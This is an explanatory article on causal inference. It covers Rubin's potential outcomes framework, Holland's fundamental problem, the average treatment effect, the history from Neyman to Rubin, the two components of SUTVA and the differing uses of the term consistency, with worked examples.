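# Rubin's Potential Outcome Framework and the SUTVA and Consistency Assumptions

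## Potential outcomes: what would happen to the same unit under each treatment

The potential outcome framework is a method for defining and estimating causal effects, commonly used in statistics, epidemiology, economics and political science. It defines an effect as a comparison between what happens to a person under one treatment and what would have happened to the same person over the same period under another. Many writers call it the Rubin causal model, after the American statistician Donald Rubin, who in the 1970s took a notation that statisticians had used only for randomised experiments and extended it to causal questions of every kind.

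The usual introductory example is a headache. *Causality*, the opening chapter of Rubin's textbook with the economist Guido Imbens (Imbens and Rubin, 2015), works through it in detail. A person with a headache can take an aspirin now or go without, and whether she still has the headache an hour later may depend on her choice. Let W = 1 if she takes the aspirin and W = 0 if she does not. Let Y(1) be her outcome an hour later if she takes it, and Y(0) her outcome at that same moment if she does not, with 1 for a headache and 0 for none. The pair (Y(0), Y(1)) can therefore take four values.

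| What the aspirin would do | Y(1), with aspirin | Y(0), without | Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a headache that would have lasted | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing: the headache lasts either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing: the headache goes either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prolong a headache that would have gone | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The person at that moment is the *unit*. A unit can equally be a plot of land, a firm or a classroom, so long as one fixes the time as well as the thing. The *treatment* is the condition the unit is exposed to, and going without counts as one. By custom W = 1 marks the more active course and W = 0 the control, though one could swap the labels without changing anything of substance. Y(1) and Y(0) are the unit's *potential outcomes*, one for each treatment. Before she decides, either could still come about. Once she swallows the tablet, Y(1) becomes a fact, the observed outcome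 Y, and Y(0) becomes the *counterfactual outcome*, the one belonging to the treatment she did not receive. The *unit-level effect* is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). (For some outcomes a ratio would serve better, and the framework allows it.)

This definition does not depend on what she actually does. If she belongs to the first row, taking the aspirin would clear her headache, and this is true even if she does not take it. Imbens and Rubin emphasize this point because it separates defining an effect from learning its value. Defining the effect only requires imagining both actions clearly, but learning its value also requires data and assumptions.

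### Relative to what, and at what moment

Suppose a second painkiller would also have cleared the headache. Relative to no tablet at all, the effect of the aspirin is −1; relative to the second painkiller it is 0. Neither number is "the" effect of aspirin. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put the general point in one line: "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". Paul Holland was a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, and his paper did much to fix the framework's vocabulary. Everyday speech tends to hide the second term. "A caused B" sounds complete, but a speaker nearly always means A as against some state of affairs without A, and the trouble starts when there are several of those. Imbens and Rubin give the case of a woman who got a good job because she went to college. Had she not enrolled, would she have joined the army, or an artists'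 colony? Each alternative supplies a different Y(0), so the sentence has no single effect behind it until someone picks one. (Whether sex or race can be a treatment at all, when it is hard to name the action that would have changed it, is a matter of long dispute.)

Holland thought that David Hume's analysis of causation, in which an effect invariably follows its cause, lacked the comparison between what would happen to the same unit under each treatment. Courts have long used this comparison. Under the "but-for" standard, damages are the difference between the plaintiff's actual economic position and the position the plaintiff would have been in but for the harmful act.

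A unit is a particular person or object at a particular time, so someone who takes an aspirin for Monday's headache and nothing for Thursday's provides data on two units. She may have become less sensitive to the drug in between, or Thursday's headache may have been milder from the start. Treating the two days as alike can be reasonable, but it assumes that two units are similar. Imbens and Rubin object to building this assumption into the definition of a unit, where people are unlikely to question it.

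For the same reason, a before-and-after comparison does not define an effect. Suppose her head hurts at noon, she takes the aspirin, and the pain is gone at one o'clock. This history fits the first row of the table, where the aspirin relieved the headache, and equally the third row, where the headache would have gone away anyway. The effect compares her head at one o'clock with the aspirin to her head at one o'clock without it, but the change since noon shows only what happened after she took it.

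A puzzle that Frederic Lord published in 1967 shows how easily this goes wrong in data that look richer. A university wants to know how its dining hall food affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs by sex. It weighs everyone in September and again in June. Some men gain weight and others lose it, but the distribution of men's weights is the same in both months. The same is true of the women, who are lighter on average. One statistician concludes that the diet has no effect on either sex. Another compares men and women who started at the same weight, finds that the men gained on average and the women lost, and concludes that the diet adds weight to men relative to women.

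Imbens and Rubin address the disagreement between the two statisticians by defining the potential outcomes. Y(1) is a student's June weight on the dining-hall diet, and Y(0) is the same student's June weight on some other diet. Every student ate in the halls, so the university never observed Y(0). Both statisticians describe the data correctly, but neither can draw a causal conclusion without a further assumption about what students would have weighed on the other diet. The first would be right if each student's June weight on that diet would have been the same as their September weight, but the data can't show whether this is true.

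### The fundamental problem and two ways round it

The dining halls are an extreme case of a difficulty that affects every causal question. We can observe Y(1) or Y(0) for a given unit, but never both, so we can never observe the effect. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The problem is obvious when a ten-year-old spends the year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and takes a test in June, because we cannot observe the score she would have had on the other programme. People hardly notice it when they flick a light switch and see the lamp come on, and they will claim to know what would have happened without the flick. Holland replies that this claim rests on assumptions, which would look much weaker if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

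Holland emphasized the word "observe". Someone who cannot observe both outcomes may still know a good deal about the missing one, and Holland distinguished two general ways of learning about it.

Holland's scientific solution is to assume that certain moments, or certain units, are alike. For moments, this takes two assumptions. The first, temporal stability, is that the response to the control does not depend on when one applies it. The second, causal transience, is that applying the control to a unit and measuring the result does not affect its later response to the treatment. If both hold, one can look at the lamp with the switch off, flick the switch, look again, and subtract. This fails for the schoolgirl because after a year of the standard programme she is a year older and has learned the arithmetic, and neither change can be undone.

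Holland used the term unit homogeneity for the assumption that two units have the same Y(1) and the same Y(0). Under this assumption, one can treat the first unit, leave the second untreated, and take the difference in their outcomes as the treatment effect. Laboratory scientists work hard to make the assumption plausible by preparing specimens that match in every respect that seems relevant. They can convince themselves and their colleagues this way, but they cannot prove the assumption, because a proof would require outcomes they cannot observe.

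The statistical solution gives up on the single unit and asks about an average over a population. The *average treatment effect* (ATE) is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all the units in that population, and because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means,

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over the population. The right-hand side looks like a trivial rearrangement, but it is what makes the approach work. On the left, each unit has to supply both of its outcomes. On the right, some units can supply information about the average of Y(1) and quite different units can supply information about the average of Y(0). How one selects the two groups then matters a great deal, which is why experimenters randomise.

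### The average treatment effect for four patients

Imbens and Rubin illustrate the average with four imaginary patients, each of whom could have a drug (W = 0) or surgery (W = 1). The outcome is how many years the patient survives afterwards.

| Patient | Y(0), drug | Y(1), surgery | Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 2 |

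No doctor could compile this table, because it shows each patient's outcome under both treatments and only one of them can be observed. Two columns are enough only under the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which holds that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's survival and that there are no hidden differences between one operation and the next.

The ATE is two years, whether we average the individual effects in the last column or subtract the average survival under the drug from the average under surgery (6 − 4). Most other summaries don't give the same answer both ways. Median survival is 6 years under surgery and 3.5 under the drug, a difference of 2.5, but the median of the four individual effects is 1.5. An investigator who saw only the surgery outcome for some patients and only the drug outcome for the others could hope to learn the difference in medians,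 but would have no direct way to learn the median of the individual effects. This is a large part of why the literature settled on means.

The table also shows the error that can result from wrongly assuming unit homogeneity. Patients 1 and 3 look like a matched pair, since each would live one year on the drug. If patient 1 has the operation and lives seven years while patient 3 takes the drug and lives one, the comparison gives an effect of six years, which is correct for patient 1 but two years too high for patient 3.

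The average effect is useful to someone choosing one treatment for everyone. Holland's example is a state education director who wants the reading programme with the best average for all first-grade classes. But surgery would shorten Patient 2's life by a year, and the average of two years matches neither his effect nor anyone else's in the table. If he is the unit of interest, Holland says, the average may be irrelevant however carefully one estimates it. The average represents every unit only if the effect is the same for all of them, an assumption statisticians call constant effect or additivity. One can partly check this assumption by estimating the average effect separately in subgroups. If the averages differ, the effect is not constant, but if they agree, it may still vary within the subgroups.

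In 1935, Jerzy Neyman and R. A. Fisher clashed over which hypothesis a field trial tests. As Holland reconstructs it, Fisher's null hypothesis was that the treatment makes no difference to any plot, and Neyman's was that the differences average out to zero. Neyman found the question of effects on single plots "uninteresting and academic". Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann took individual effects more seriously in their introduction to statistics, which they dedicated to Neyman. *From urn models to box models* (Lin, Dudoit and colleagues, 2024), a study of how textbooks have taught Neyman's ideas, quotes the 1970 edition on a drug that speeds recovery by two months in half the patients and slows it by two months in the rest. The average effect is zero, but for Hodges and Lehmann the important question is which patients should get the drug.

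### From crop plots to the Rubin causal model

Neyman had set out the idea twelve years before that quarrel, in a Polish essay on agricultural trials that was later translated into English as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990). He imagined a field of equal plots and several varieties of a crop, and gave each plot one number for each variety, the yield that variety would produce there. He called these numbers "unknown potential yields". He represented the trial with one urn per variety, each holding a ball for every plot, marked with that plot's potential yield for that variety. Whenever someone draws a ball, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the other urns. This rule expresses the fundamental problem of causal inference, because once a plot is sown with one variety, no one can then observe what it would have yielded with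 another.

Neyman used this scheme to show that the difference between the average drawn yields of two varieties equals, on average, the difference between their true averages over the whole field. In today's terms, the difference in means is an unbiased estimate of the ATE. The formula for the estimate's precision contains the correlation between a plot's yields under the two varieties, which he could not estimate because no plot shows both yields. He advised setting the correlation to its maximum, 1, and accepting that the resulting margin of error would often be too wide.

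Potential outcomes notation spread more widely than Neyman's 1923 essay. Lin and colleagues found no mention of the essay in eleven textbooks from the 1950s, including Neyman's own, though a twelfth, by Henry Scheffé, credited it in a footnote. By then, specialists in experimental design routinely used the notation. When Holland looked for its source in 1986, he traced it back only to Neyman's 1935 paper.

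Potential outcome notation was rare outside experiments. In *A Brief History of the Potential Outcomes Approach to Causal Inference*, Imbens and Rubin (2015) report that the same statisticians who used it for randomised trials dropped it for observational data, where no investigator had assigned the treatment. Instead, they regressed the observed outcome on the treatment and other measured variables, and read the treatment's coefficient as its effect. This practice seems to go back to Udny Yule in 1899. Some economists came closer to potential outcomes. Imbens and Rubin cite Jan Tinbergen, who in 1930 distinguished the demand and supply there would be at any imaginable price from the price the market settled on. In the mid-1970s Rubin, visiting Berkeley, asked Neyman why nobody used the notation more widely. Neyman answered, without mentioning that the notation was his, that defining causal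 effects without randomisation was too speculative.

In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, Rubin (1974) defined the effect on a unit as the difference between its outcomes at a stated later time under two treatments, each starting at the same earlier time. The definition does not depend on how the unit came to receive its treatment, so it applies to surveys as well as trials. Rubin advised randomising whenever possible, but accepted carefully controlled data from non-randomised studies as a reasonable and often necessary substitute. He took the average effect as "the desired typical effect" (quoted in *Problem of causal inference*, a chapter of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data). After papers in 1975 and 1977, Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, gave a central place to the *assignment mechanism*, the process that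 determines which unit gets which treatment.

Gelman (2017), in the short encyclopaedia entry *Donald Rubin*, calls it a conceptual leap to treat the outcomes with and without treatment as two separate variables when at most one can ever be seen. Holland (1986) named the approach "Rubin's model" but acknowledged that Rubin himself would date the ideas to Fisher. Economists took up the approach around 1990. Writers who want to credit the older work call it the Neyman–Rubin model.

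### Causal inference as a missing-data problem

Rubin's way of looking at all this is that causal inference is a problem of missing data. Suppose patients 1 and 2 have the operation, and patients 3 and 4 take the drug. A hospital's records would then contain this much of the table:

| Patient | W | Y(0), drug | Y(1), surgery | Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ? | 7 | ? |
| 2 | 1 | ? | 5 | ? |
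| 3 | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | ? | ? |

Half the potential outcomes are missing, so every individual effect is unknown. With more treatments, a larger share is missing. In a trial of ten crop varieties, nine in ten potential yields are missing. Estimating an effect means filling in the missing outcomes, or at least their average, and the four recorded outcomes are not enough to determine those values. They are consistent with surgery making no difference to anyone, if each patient's missing outcome equals the recorded one, and with surgery adding two years on average, if the missing outcomes are those in the full table.

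The analyst therefore has to use other information, most obviously the outcomes of other patients. If patients 1 and 3 had the same illness at the same stage, the one year that patient 3 survived on the drug is a sensible guess at patient 1's missing Y(0). Statisticians call such a guess an imputation. Imbens and Rubin recommend basing it on covariates, which are features of the unit that the treatment cannot have altered, usually because they were fixed before it began. In the aspirin example, the severity of the headache before treatment is a covariate. It predicts how the head will feel an hour later, and it may also have influenced whether the person took the aspirin.

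A missing potential outcome differs from ordinary missing data. When a respondent skips a question about income, the income exists, and a more persistent interviewer might have obtained it. Patient 1 never took the drug, so the patient's outcome on the drug never occurred and cannot be recovered. The two problems still share a structure, and Rubin worked on both at the same time. His 1976 paper on when an analyst can ignore the reasons data are missing appeared between his causal papers of 1975 and 1977. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three current frameworks, still introduces potential outcomes in terms of missing data.

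An investigator therefore has to ask why each value is missing. In a survey, the question is why some people did not answer. In a causal study, a value is missing because the patient received the other treatment, so the question is how patients came to receive the treatment they did. Patient 1 may have had surgery because of a coin flip, or because a surgeon judged that the drug would do him little good. If a coin flip decided it, patients on the drug are a fair guide to how he would have done without surgery. If the surgeon's judgment did, they may not be, because the surgeon expected him to do worse on the drug than they did.

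## SUTVA: reducing many possible outcomes to one per treatment

The table of four imaginary patients needed only two columns of outcomes because it assumed SUTVA, as does any use of the symbols Y(1) and Y(0). Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, remarks that the notation seems intuitive but "has some hidden assumptions". The easiest way to see what these assumptions do is to count the possible outcomes without them.

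### Counting outcomes without SUTVA

Ann and Ben are sitting in the same room, both with headaches, and each can take an aspirin. (The example comes from *Causality*, where Imbens and Rubin call the pair "You" and "I".) Assume for now that the two tablets are equally good. Without further assumptions, Ann's headache an hour from now may depend on Ben's tablet as well as her own. Ben is quiet if he takes his aspirin, but otherwise he complains incessantly, which keeps Ann's headache going even if she has taken hers.

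A treatment for Ann is therefore a list with two entries, hers and Ben's, and there are four possible lists. Suppose her headache would last if she took nothing, whatever Ben did. Her four potential outcomes are below, with her entry first in each list and 1 meaning she has a headache.

| Ann takes | Ben takes | Ann an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | Y(0, 0) = 1 |
| aspirin | nothing | Y(1, 0) = 1 |
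| nothing | aspirin | Y(0, 1) = 1 |
| aspirin | aspirin | Y(1, 1) = 0 |

Ann's four potential outcomes allow six pairwise comparisons, each of which is a causal effect. Two change only Ann's tablet, two change only Ben's, and two change both. The two that change only Ann's tablet give different effects. If Ben goes without aspirin, Ann's aspirin does nothing for her, since Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 0. If Ben takes aspirin, Ann's clears her headache, since Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = −1. Ann's outcome with aspirin is 1 or 0 depending on Ben, so Y(1) is not yet well defined. Ben also has four potential outcomes and six comparisons.

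With N people and two treatments, there are 2^N possible lists of who gets which treatment. Without any assumptions, each person has a separate potential outcome for every list.

| Units | Outcomes per unit, no assumption | Outcomes in the whole group | Outcomes in the whole group under SUTVA | Outcomes anyone can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | 40 | 20 |

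With 20 units, an investigator observes half of the potential outcomes under SUTVA, but only 20 out of nearly 21 million without it. *Elements of estimation theory for causal effects* (2017) gives the general number of potential outcomes for the whole group without SUTVA as N × 2^N, and concludes that a missing-data problem of this size is unlikely to yield useful inferences without some added restriction.

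The design of an experiment rules out some of the lists. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, imagine a school that assigns a fifth of its students at random to a programme promoting volunteering. If the school has 20 students, there are 4,845 ways to choose the four who take part. The design never produces the list in which all 20 take part or the list in which nobody does, but the ATE, read literally, compares these two lists. To estimate the ATE from the experiment, the school has to assume that a student who joins the programme with three others would volunteer just as much if the whole school joined. Aronow and colleagues show that a weaker condition, under which outcomes are stable across the lists the design can produce, is enough to keep the experimental comparison causal, but only SUTVA supports conclusions about lists that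 the design can't produce.

Surveys depend on a similar assumption. Suppose a researcher puts ten historical rebel groups in random order, interviews the first three, and asks each how many members it had. There are 720 possible interview schedules, and each group appears in 216 of them. The researcher can speak of "the number group three would report" only by assuming that group three would give the same figure in all 216, regardless of when it was interviewed and which other groups were included.

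### No interference and no hidden versions

SUTVA has two components. One is *no interference*, which means that a unit's outcome does not depend on other units' treatments. Whenever two lists of treatments for all N units, a and b, give unit i the same treatment, Y_i(a) = Y_i(b).

For Ann, this means that Y(1, 0) = Y(1, 1) and Y(0, 0) = Y(0, 1), so her four potential outcomes reduce to two. Of her six comparisons, the two that change only Ben's tablet become zero, and the other four all equal Y(1) − Y(0). The condition is false in the shared room, where Y(1, 0) is 1 and Y(1, 1) is 0. It is hard to doubt if Ben is in another town and the two never speak. When the condition holds, the analyst can label each outcome by the unit's own treatment and write Y_i(w) "without ambiguity" (*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, 2016).

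There is still a way for Y_i(w) to be ambiguous. Put Ann and Ben in different towns, and suppose that some of the aspirin tablets on sale are new and at full strength while others have expired and lost most of their effect. Each person now has three treatments to choose from, two of which carry the label "aspirin". If a full-strength tablet would clear Ann's headache and an expired one would not, then Y(1) is again 0 or 1, this time depending on the tablet. (With both problems at once, two people and three treatments give nine lists, so each person has nine outcomes and 36 possible comparisons.)

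The *no hidden versions* condition removes this ambiguity. It requires that if unit i could receive either of two versions of treatment w, s or t, its outcome is the same under s as under t. Each treatment label then determines one outcome for each unit.

Imbens and Rubin explain that the tablets could meet this condition if the expired one worked as well as the new one for everybody, or if Ann could get only full-strength tablets and Ben only expired ones, so that neither faced two versions. They add that SUTVA might also hold if the treatment were redefined as a tablet drawn at random from the stock. Ann's outcome would then be a chance of a headache instead of a definite headache or none.

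The drawback of this redefinition is that Ann's outcome under "a random aspirin" now depends partly on the stock. If half the stock has expired, her chance of still having a headache is one in two, and if nine tenths has expired, it is nine in ten. *Nested Instrumental Variables Analysis* (2024) distinguishes *primitive* potential outcomes, which do not depend on how units come to receive their treatments, from *derived* potential outcomes, which do. Both kinds can be well defined, but SUTVA is a condition on the primitive ones, and it is violated when one label covers two versions that act differently.

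### How the wording developed

Neyman's 1923 urn model implicitly assumed no interference between plots, since the yield marked on a ball did not depend on what grew on the neighbouring plots. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) credits Rubin with pointing this out in his discussion of Neyman's essay.

The British statistician David Cox named the condition in his 1958 book *Planning of Experiments*. He required the observation on one unit to be "unaffected by the particular assignment of treatments to the other units", and called a failure of this requirement interference. *The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA)*, a blog post that collects the main passages, also quotes his view that in many experiments the units are physically distinct and the requirement holds automatically, but that difficulties can arise if units are in contact or if the experimenter uses the same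 object as a unit several times.

Cox's warning about reusing the same object also covers one person treated on different days. Ann on Monday and Ann on Thursday are then separate units, so if Monday's aspirin still affects her on Thursday, one unit's treatment has changed another unit's outcome. Rubin's 1978 paper adopted Cox's condition and mentioned this carry-over, in trials that give each patient several treatments in turn, as the common exception. Economists who follow the same people or firms over time often handle carry-over by giving each one a potential outcome for every history of its own treatments. Two periods make four histories and six comparisons, as with Ann and Ben. "Even this notation already makes a key assumption", according to *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), because it leaves out everybody else's treatments.

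Rubin introduced the name "stable unit-treatment value assumption" in 1980, in a published comment on an article about Fisher's randomisation test. His definition, as quoted by Aronow and colleagues, is that if unit i is exposed to treatment j, the observed value will be Y_ij, so that there is no interference in Cox's sense and there are no versions of treatments leading to "technical errors". Other writers call the opening clause, which ties the potential outcome to the observed one, consistency. The phrase "technical errors" comes from Neyman's 1935 paper, where, according to Lin and colleagues, it referred to a random element in the potential outcomes themselves, so that a plot sown with one variety had a range of possible yields instead of a single one.

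In 1986 Rubin restated the assumption more broadly, so that a unit's value of Y under a treatment would be the same whatever treatments the other units received and "no matter what mechanism is used to assign treatment t to unit u". Suppose a patient would rest and drink more water if she chose a drug herself, but not if a trial allotted it to her. Her outcome under the drug then depends on how she came to take it, and the label "drug" covers two versions of the treatment. The clause about assignment matters in Rubin's programme because using potential outcomes outside randomised trials assumes that Y(1) means the same thing in a trial as it does in a clinic where people decide for themselves.

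By 1990, Rubin was writing that violations "appear" to occur most commonly in two ways, through versions of treatment and through interference. Diamond's *Thoughts on SUTVA (Part II)* quotes the passage. The word "appear" suggests that the core idea is stability, meaning that each unit has one value for each treatment, and that the two familiar conditions are the usual ways stability fails.

Later authors do not all use the name SUTVA in the same way. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* reports that epidemiologists often use it only for no interference, and call the other component consistency or treatment-variation irrelevance. Ding also calls that component consistency, but uses SUTVA for both components together. So when a paper states that SUTVA holds, readers may need to check whether its author considered different versions of the treatment.

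### Three misreadings

Imbens and Rubin require only that Y_i(w) be definite for each unit and each treatment. Different units can receive different versions of a treatment, although people often assume they can't. For example, if Ann has access only to full-strength tablets and Ben only to expired ones, each still has one definite outcome under treatment. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a flu vaccine trial, in which SUTVA would hold as long as all participants received the same dose and formulation on the same schedule, administered in exactly the same manner, and each stayed in a separate facility with limited contact with anyone else. These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary.

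The average has a different meaning in such a case. The ATE for Ann and Ben is the effect of aspirin as each of them would actually get it, and it does not predict what a fresh tablet would do for Ben. Requiring participants to be isolated is too strict for a similar reason. They may mix freely if mixing does not alter the outcome under study. Mixing does affect who gets influenza, so NHS England is right that an ordinary trial of the vaccine would violate SUTVA.

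Another misreading takes "no hidden versions" to mean that outcomes are not random. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (June 2026) discusses a conference talk in which Spiegelman argued that SUTVA is "mostly not necessary" for valid causal inference. The post lists the two parts of the assumption as no interference and "deterministic potential outcomes", and objects to the second because real outcomes are stochastic. This reading has some basis in the 1980 wording, since Neyman's technical errors were random. But Imbens and Rubin explicitly let Y_i(w) be a probability distribution, as with the tablet drawn from a mixed stock. The distribution for each unit and treatment is what must be stable. The statistician Philip Dawid makes this explicit in his stable unit treatment distribution assumption, which a set of Oxford course notes, *Causal assumptions*, describes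 as slightly weaker than SUTVA.

Random assignment does not rule out interference either, though some people suppose it does. *The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA)* concludes from an econometrics textbook by Jeffrey Wooldridge that random assignment subsumes SUTVA. But the passage it quotes is about random *sampling*, which in Wooldridge's setup means that the units' data are independent of one another, and so excludes interference. If one coin decides whether Ann takes an aspirin and another decides for Ben, the coins determine which of the four lists comes about, but not what Ann's head would be like under each list. When Ben's coin leaves him without aspirin, he still complains, and his complaining can still affect Ann's headache.

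### An assumption that rests on outside knowledge

Imbens and Rubin classify SUTVA as an *exclusion restriction*, meaning any assumption that uses outside knowledge of the subject to rule out a particular causal effect. Estimating the effect of aspirin requires first assuming that certain other effects are zero, and each component of SUTVA is one such assumption. No interference means that changing Ben's tablet while keeping Ann's the same has no effect on Ann. No hidden versions means that swapping her full-strength tablet for an expired one has no effect on her either.

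Ann's own data cannot settle the matter, because she goes through only one of the four lists. Imbens and Rubin sketch an experiment on many people instead. The experimenter puts people in pairs, each pair in its own room, and randomly designates one member of each pair as the treated person and the other as the control. In a random half of the rooms the designated treated person gets an aspirin, and in the rest a placebo. The experimenter then compares the headaches of the *control* members, none of whom had any aspirin, between the two groups of rooms. If they do better in the rooms where the other person got aspirin, there is interference.

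This comparison, though, treats each room as a unit with two potential outcomes, and so assumes that what happens in one room does not affect the others. Imbens and Rubin call this assumption a more distant version of SUTVA. If a sufferer is loud enough to be heard in other rooms, the assumption fails and the test is unreliable. One could test the assumption with pairs in separate buildings, but would then have to assume that buildings do not affect each other. The experiment also measures only an average effect. Quiet companions might relieve some people's headaches and leave others brooding over theirs, and these effects could cancel out.

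Such experiments are still worth running, because independence is usually easier to believe between people who are farther apart. Most people who doubt that roommates are independent would accept that strangers in different cities are. But each test relies on a further assumption, so researchers must eventually justify one using what is already known about medicine and physiology, or about sound.

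Gelman agrees with Spiegelman about interference because researchers can now model spillovers directly instead of arguing that they do not matter. He describes untangling spillovers as an ill-posed problem, meaning one that the data alone do not determine, and solves it by adding reasonable prior assumptions. That seems a fair description of much current practice, and Imbens and Rubin themselves present SUTVA as only one possible restriction. But the priors, like SUTVA, come from outside the data. Twenty units still have nearly 21 million potential outcomes until somebody restricts them, so the modeller has replaced SUTVA with a different assumption, often one that suits the case better.

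### Making SUTVA more plausible

Agricultural researchers dealt with interference between plots long before the term existed. Fertiliser leaches through soil, so treating one plot can feed the crop on the next. To limit this, researchers left unfertilised strips, called guard rows, between the plots. Guard rows make the no-interference assumption more credible by changing the physical setup, so the analysis doesn't need to change. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) notes that fallow rows can sometimes eliminate interference, but that investigators more often have to take it into account.

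When people cannot be kept apart, an investigator can use larger units. Children in a classroom affect one another's learning, so an investigator can assign treatments to whole classrooms or schools and measure the average outcome in each. Imbens and Rubin also mention early AIDS drug trials in which many patients took some of their assigned drug and shared the rest with other patients, hoping that nobody would be left with only a placebo. One patient's assignment therefore affected what another patient took. If groups of patients were the units, sharing within a group would not count as interference.

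Using larger units leaves fewer observed outcomes. Twenty pupils in four classes give 20 outcomes if the pupils are the units but only four if the classes are. The investigator also learns what happens when a whole class gets the new reading programme, but not what it would do for one child whose classmates carry on as before. The investigator must still assume that the classes do not affect one another.

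A less drastic option is to limit how many units get the treatment. A small job-training scheme hardly changes the competition its graduates face, while a very large one may fill the local market with people who have the same new skill. Imbens and Rubin give the extreme example of a graduate degree in statistics, whose effect on your earnings would surely be very different if everyone your age got one too. Economists call the effect that includes these market changes the general equilibrium effect, and the effect with everything else held constant the partial equilibrium effect. Keeping the scheme small helps researchers estimate the partial effect, but that estimate gives little guidance to a government that wants to train everyone.

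The most direct remedy for multiple versions of a treatment is to label each version as a separate treatment. Replacing "aspirin" and "no aspirin" with "full-strength aspirin", "expired aspirin" and "no aspirin" removes the ambiguity about the tablets. But the investigator then has to know who took which tablet, and two thirds of the potential outcomes are missing instead of half. Ding points out that the type of cigarette may matter to the effect of smoking on lung cancer, and that the type of college and the choice of major may both matter to the effect of college on income. Any of these categories could be divided further, so it is not obvious where to stop.

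The opposite approach is to keep the treatment labels and record the outcome more coarsely. Suppose a full-strength tablet would bring Ann's pain down to 1 on a ten-point scale and a slightly stale one would bring it down to 2. On that scale the two tablets are different versions of the treatment. If the study records only whether she still has a headache worth mentioning, both tablets produce the same recorded outcome and SUTVA holds. Imbens and Rubin give the example of recording whether a patient is dead or alive instead of a detailed measure of health. But such a study cannot detect any benefit too small to move a patient from one category to the other.

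## Consistency and random assignment: from potential outcomes to data

Under SUTVA, each of the four patients has exactly one survival time for surgery and one for the drug. The hospital's records contain something else: W, the treatment each patient received, and Y, how long the patient lived afterwards. One equation joins the two:

Y = W Y(1) + (1 − W) Y(0).

If a patient has surgery, W is 1, the second term is zero and Y equals Y(1). If he takes the drug, W is 0 and Y equals Y(0). Patient 1 would live seven years after surgery and one year on the drug, so if he has surgery his observed outcome is 1 × 7 + 0 × 1 = 7. An equivalent form is Y = Y(0) + W (Y(1) − Y(0)), in which the observed outcome is the patient's outcome on the drug plus, if he has surgery, the effect of surgery on him.

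This is the *consistency* rule, and most people wonder at first how it could be false. If someone takes an aspirin and dies, surely her outcome under aspirin is death. *Causal Inference*, a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, raises this very question and warns that the simplicity is deceptive. (Statisticians also call an estimator consistent if it gets closer to the true value as the sample grows, which is an unrelated use of the word.)

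The rule matters because the data contain fewer variables than the theory. Holland counts three variables in the model, W, Y(1) and Y(0), but only two observed variables, W and Y. Many researchers write down only W and Y from the start. Imbens and Rubin object that this mixes up the quantities one wants to learn with the process that determines which of them are observed.

### What authors mean by consistency

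Authors use the word for at least three different conditions, often without mentioning the others.

| Meaning | What it requires | Relation to SUTVA |
|---|---|---|
| Observation rule | A unit that received w has the observed outcome Y(w) | Part of Rubin's 1980 wording; Imbens and Rubin use it to define Y, after assuming SUTVA |
| No hidden versions | Every version of w that a unit could receive would give it the same outcome | One of SUTVA's two components |
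| Natural outcome equals assigned outcome | A unit that came to w by itself has the outcome it would have had if someone had set its treatment to w | Follows from no hidden versions, if choosing w and being given w count as two versions |

The condition on natural outcomes fails for the patient who would rest more if she chose a drug herself than if a trial assigned it to her. Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, describe a similar problem in a simulated study modelled on a trial in 31 Belarusian maternity hospitals, which offered some mothers a programme encouraging breastfeeding. A mother who decides for herself to start breastfeeding may continue for three months, but the same mother might have stopped after two weeks if she had been persuaded to start. Her baby's recorded weight at three months is then not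 the Y(1) that an intervention would produce.

*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* requires consistency only for questions about what would happen if someone manipulated the exposure, and allows the exposure to vary in form as long as its effect stays the same. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes two of the conditions in its definition, namely that there are no hidden versions and that the natural outcome equals the one an intervention would produce.

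This explains much of the confusion in textbook lists of assumptions. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) divides SUTVA into no interference and the observation rule, and calls the rule consistency. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) quotes Imbens and Rubin's wording of SUTVA, which already excludes hidden versions of treatment, and adds the observation rule as a separate assumption, also called consistency. *A review of spatial causal inference methods for environmental and epidemiological applications* (2020) separates them because SUTVA links treatments to potential outcomes, while consistency links potential outcomes to observations. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* states the observation rule but explains it as the requirement that treatment have a single well-defined meaning,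 which is a different condition.

Consistency can hold when SUTVA fails, so *Regression and Causality* (2020) goes too far in concluding that the two, though technically not identical, "very much imply the same things". When Ann and Ben have headaches in the same room and both take aspirin, Ann's observed outcome equals her potential outcome Y(1, 1). Consistency therefore holds if each potential outcome is defined by everyone's treatments, but SUTVA fails because Ben's tablet affects Ann.

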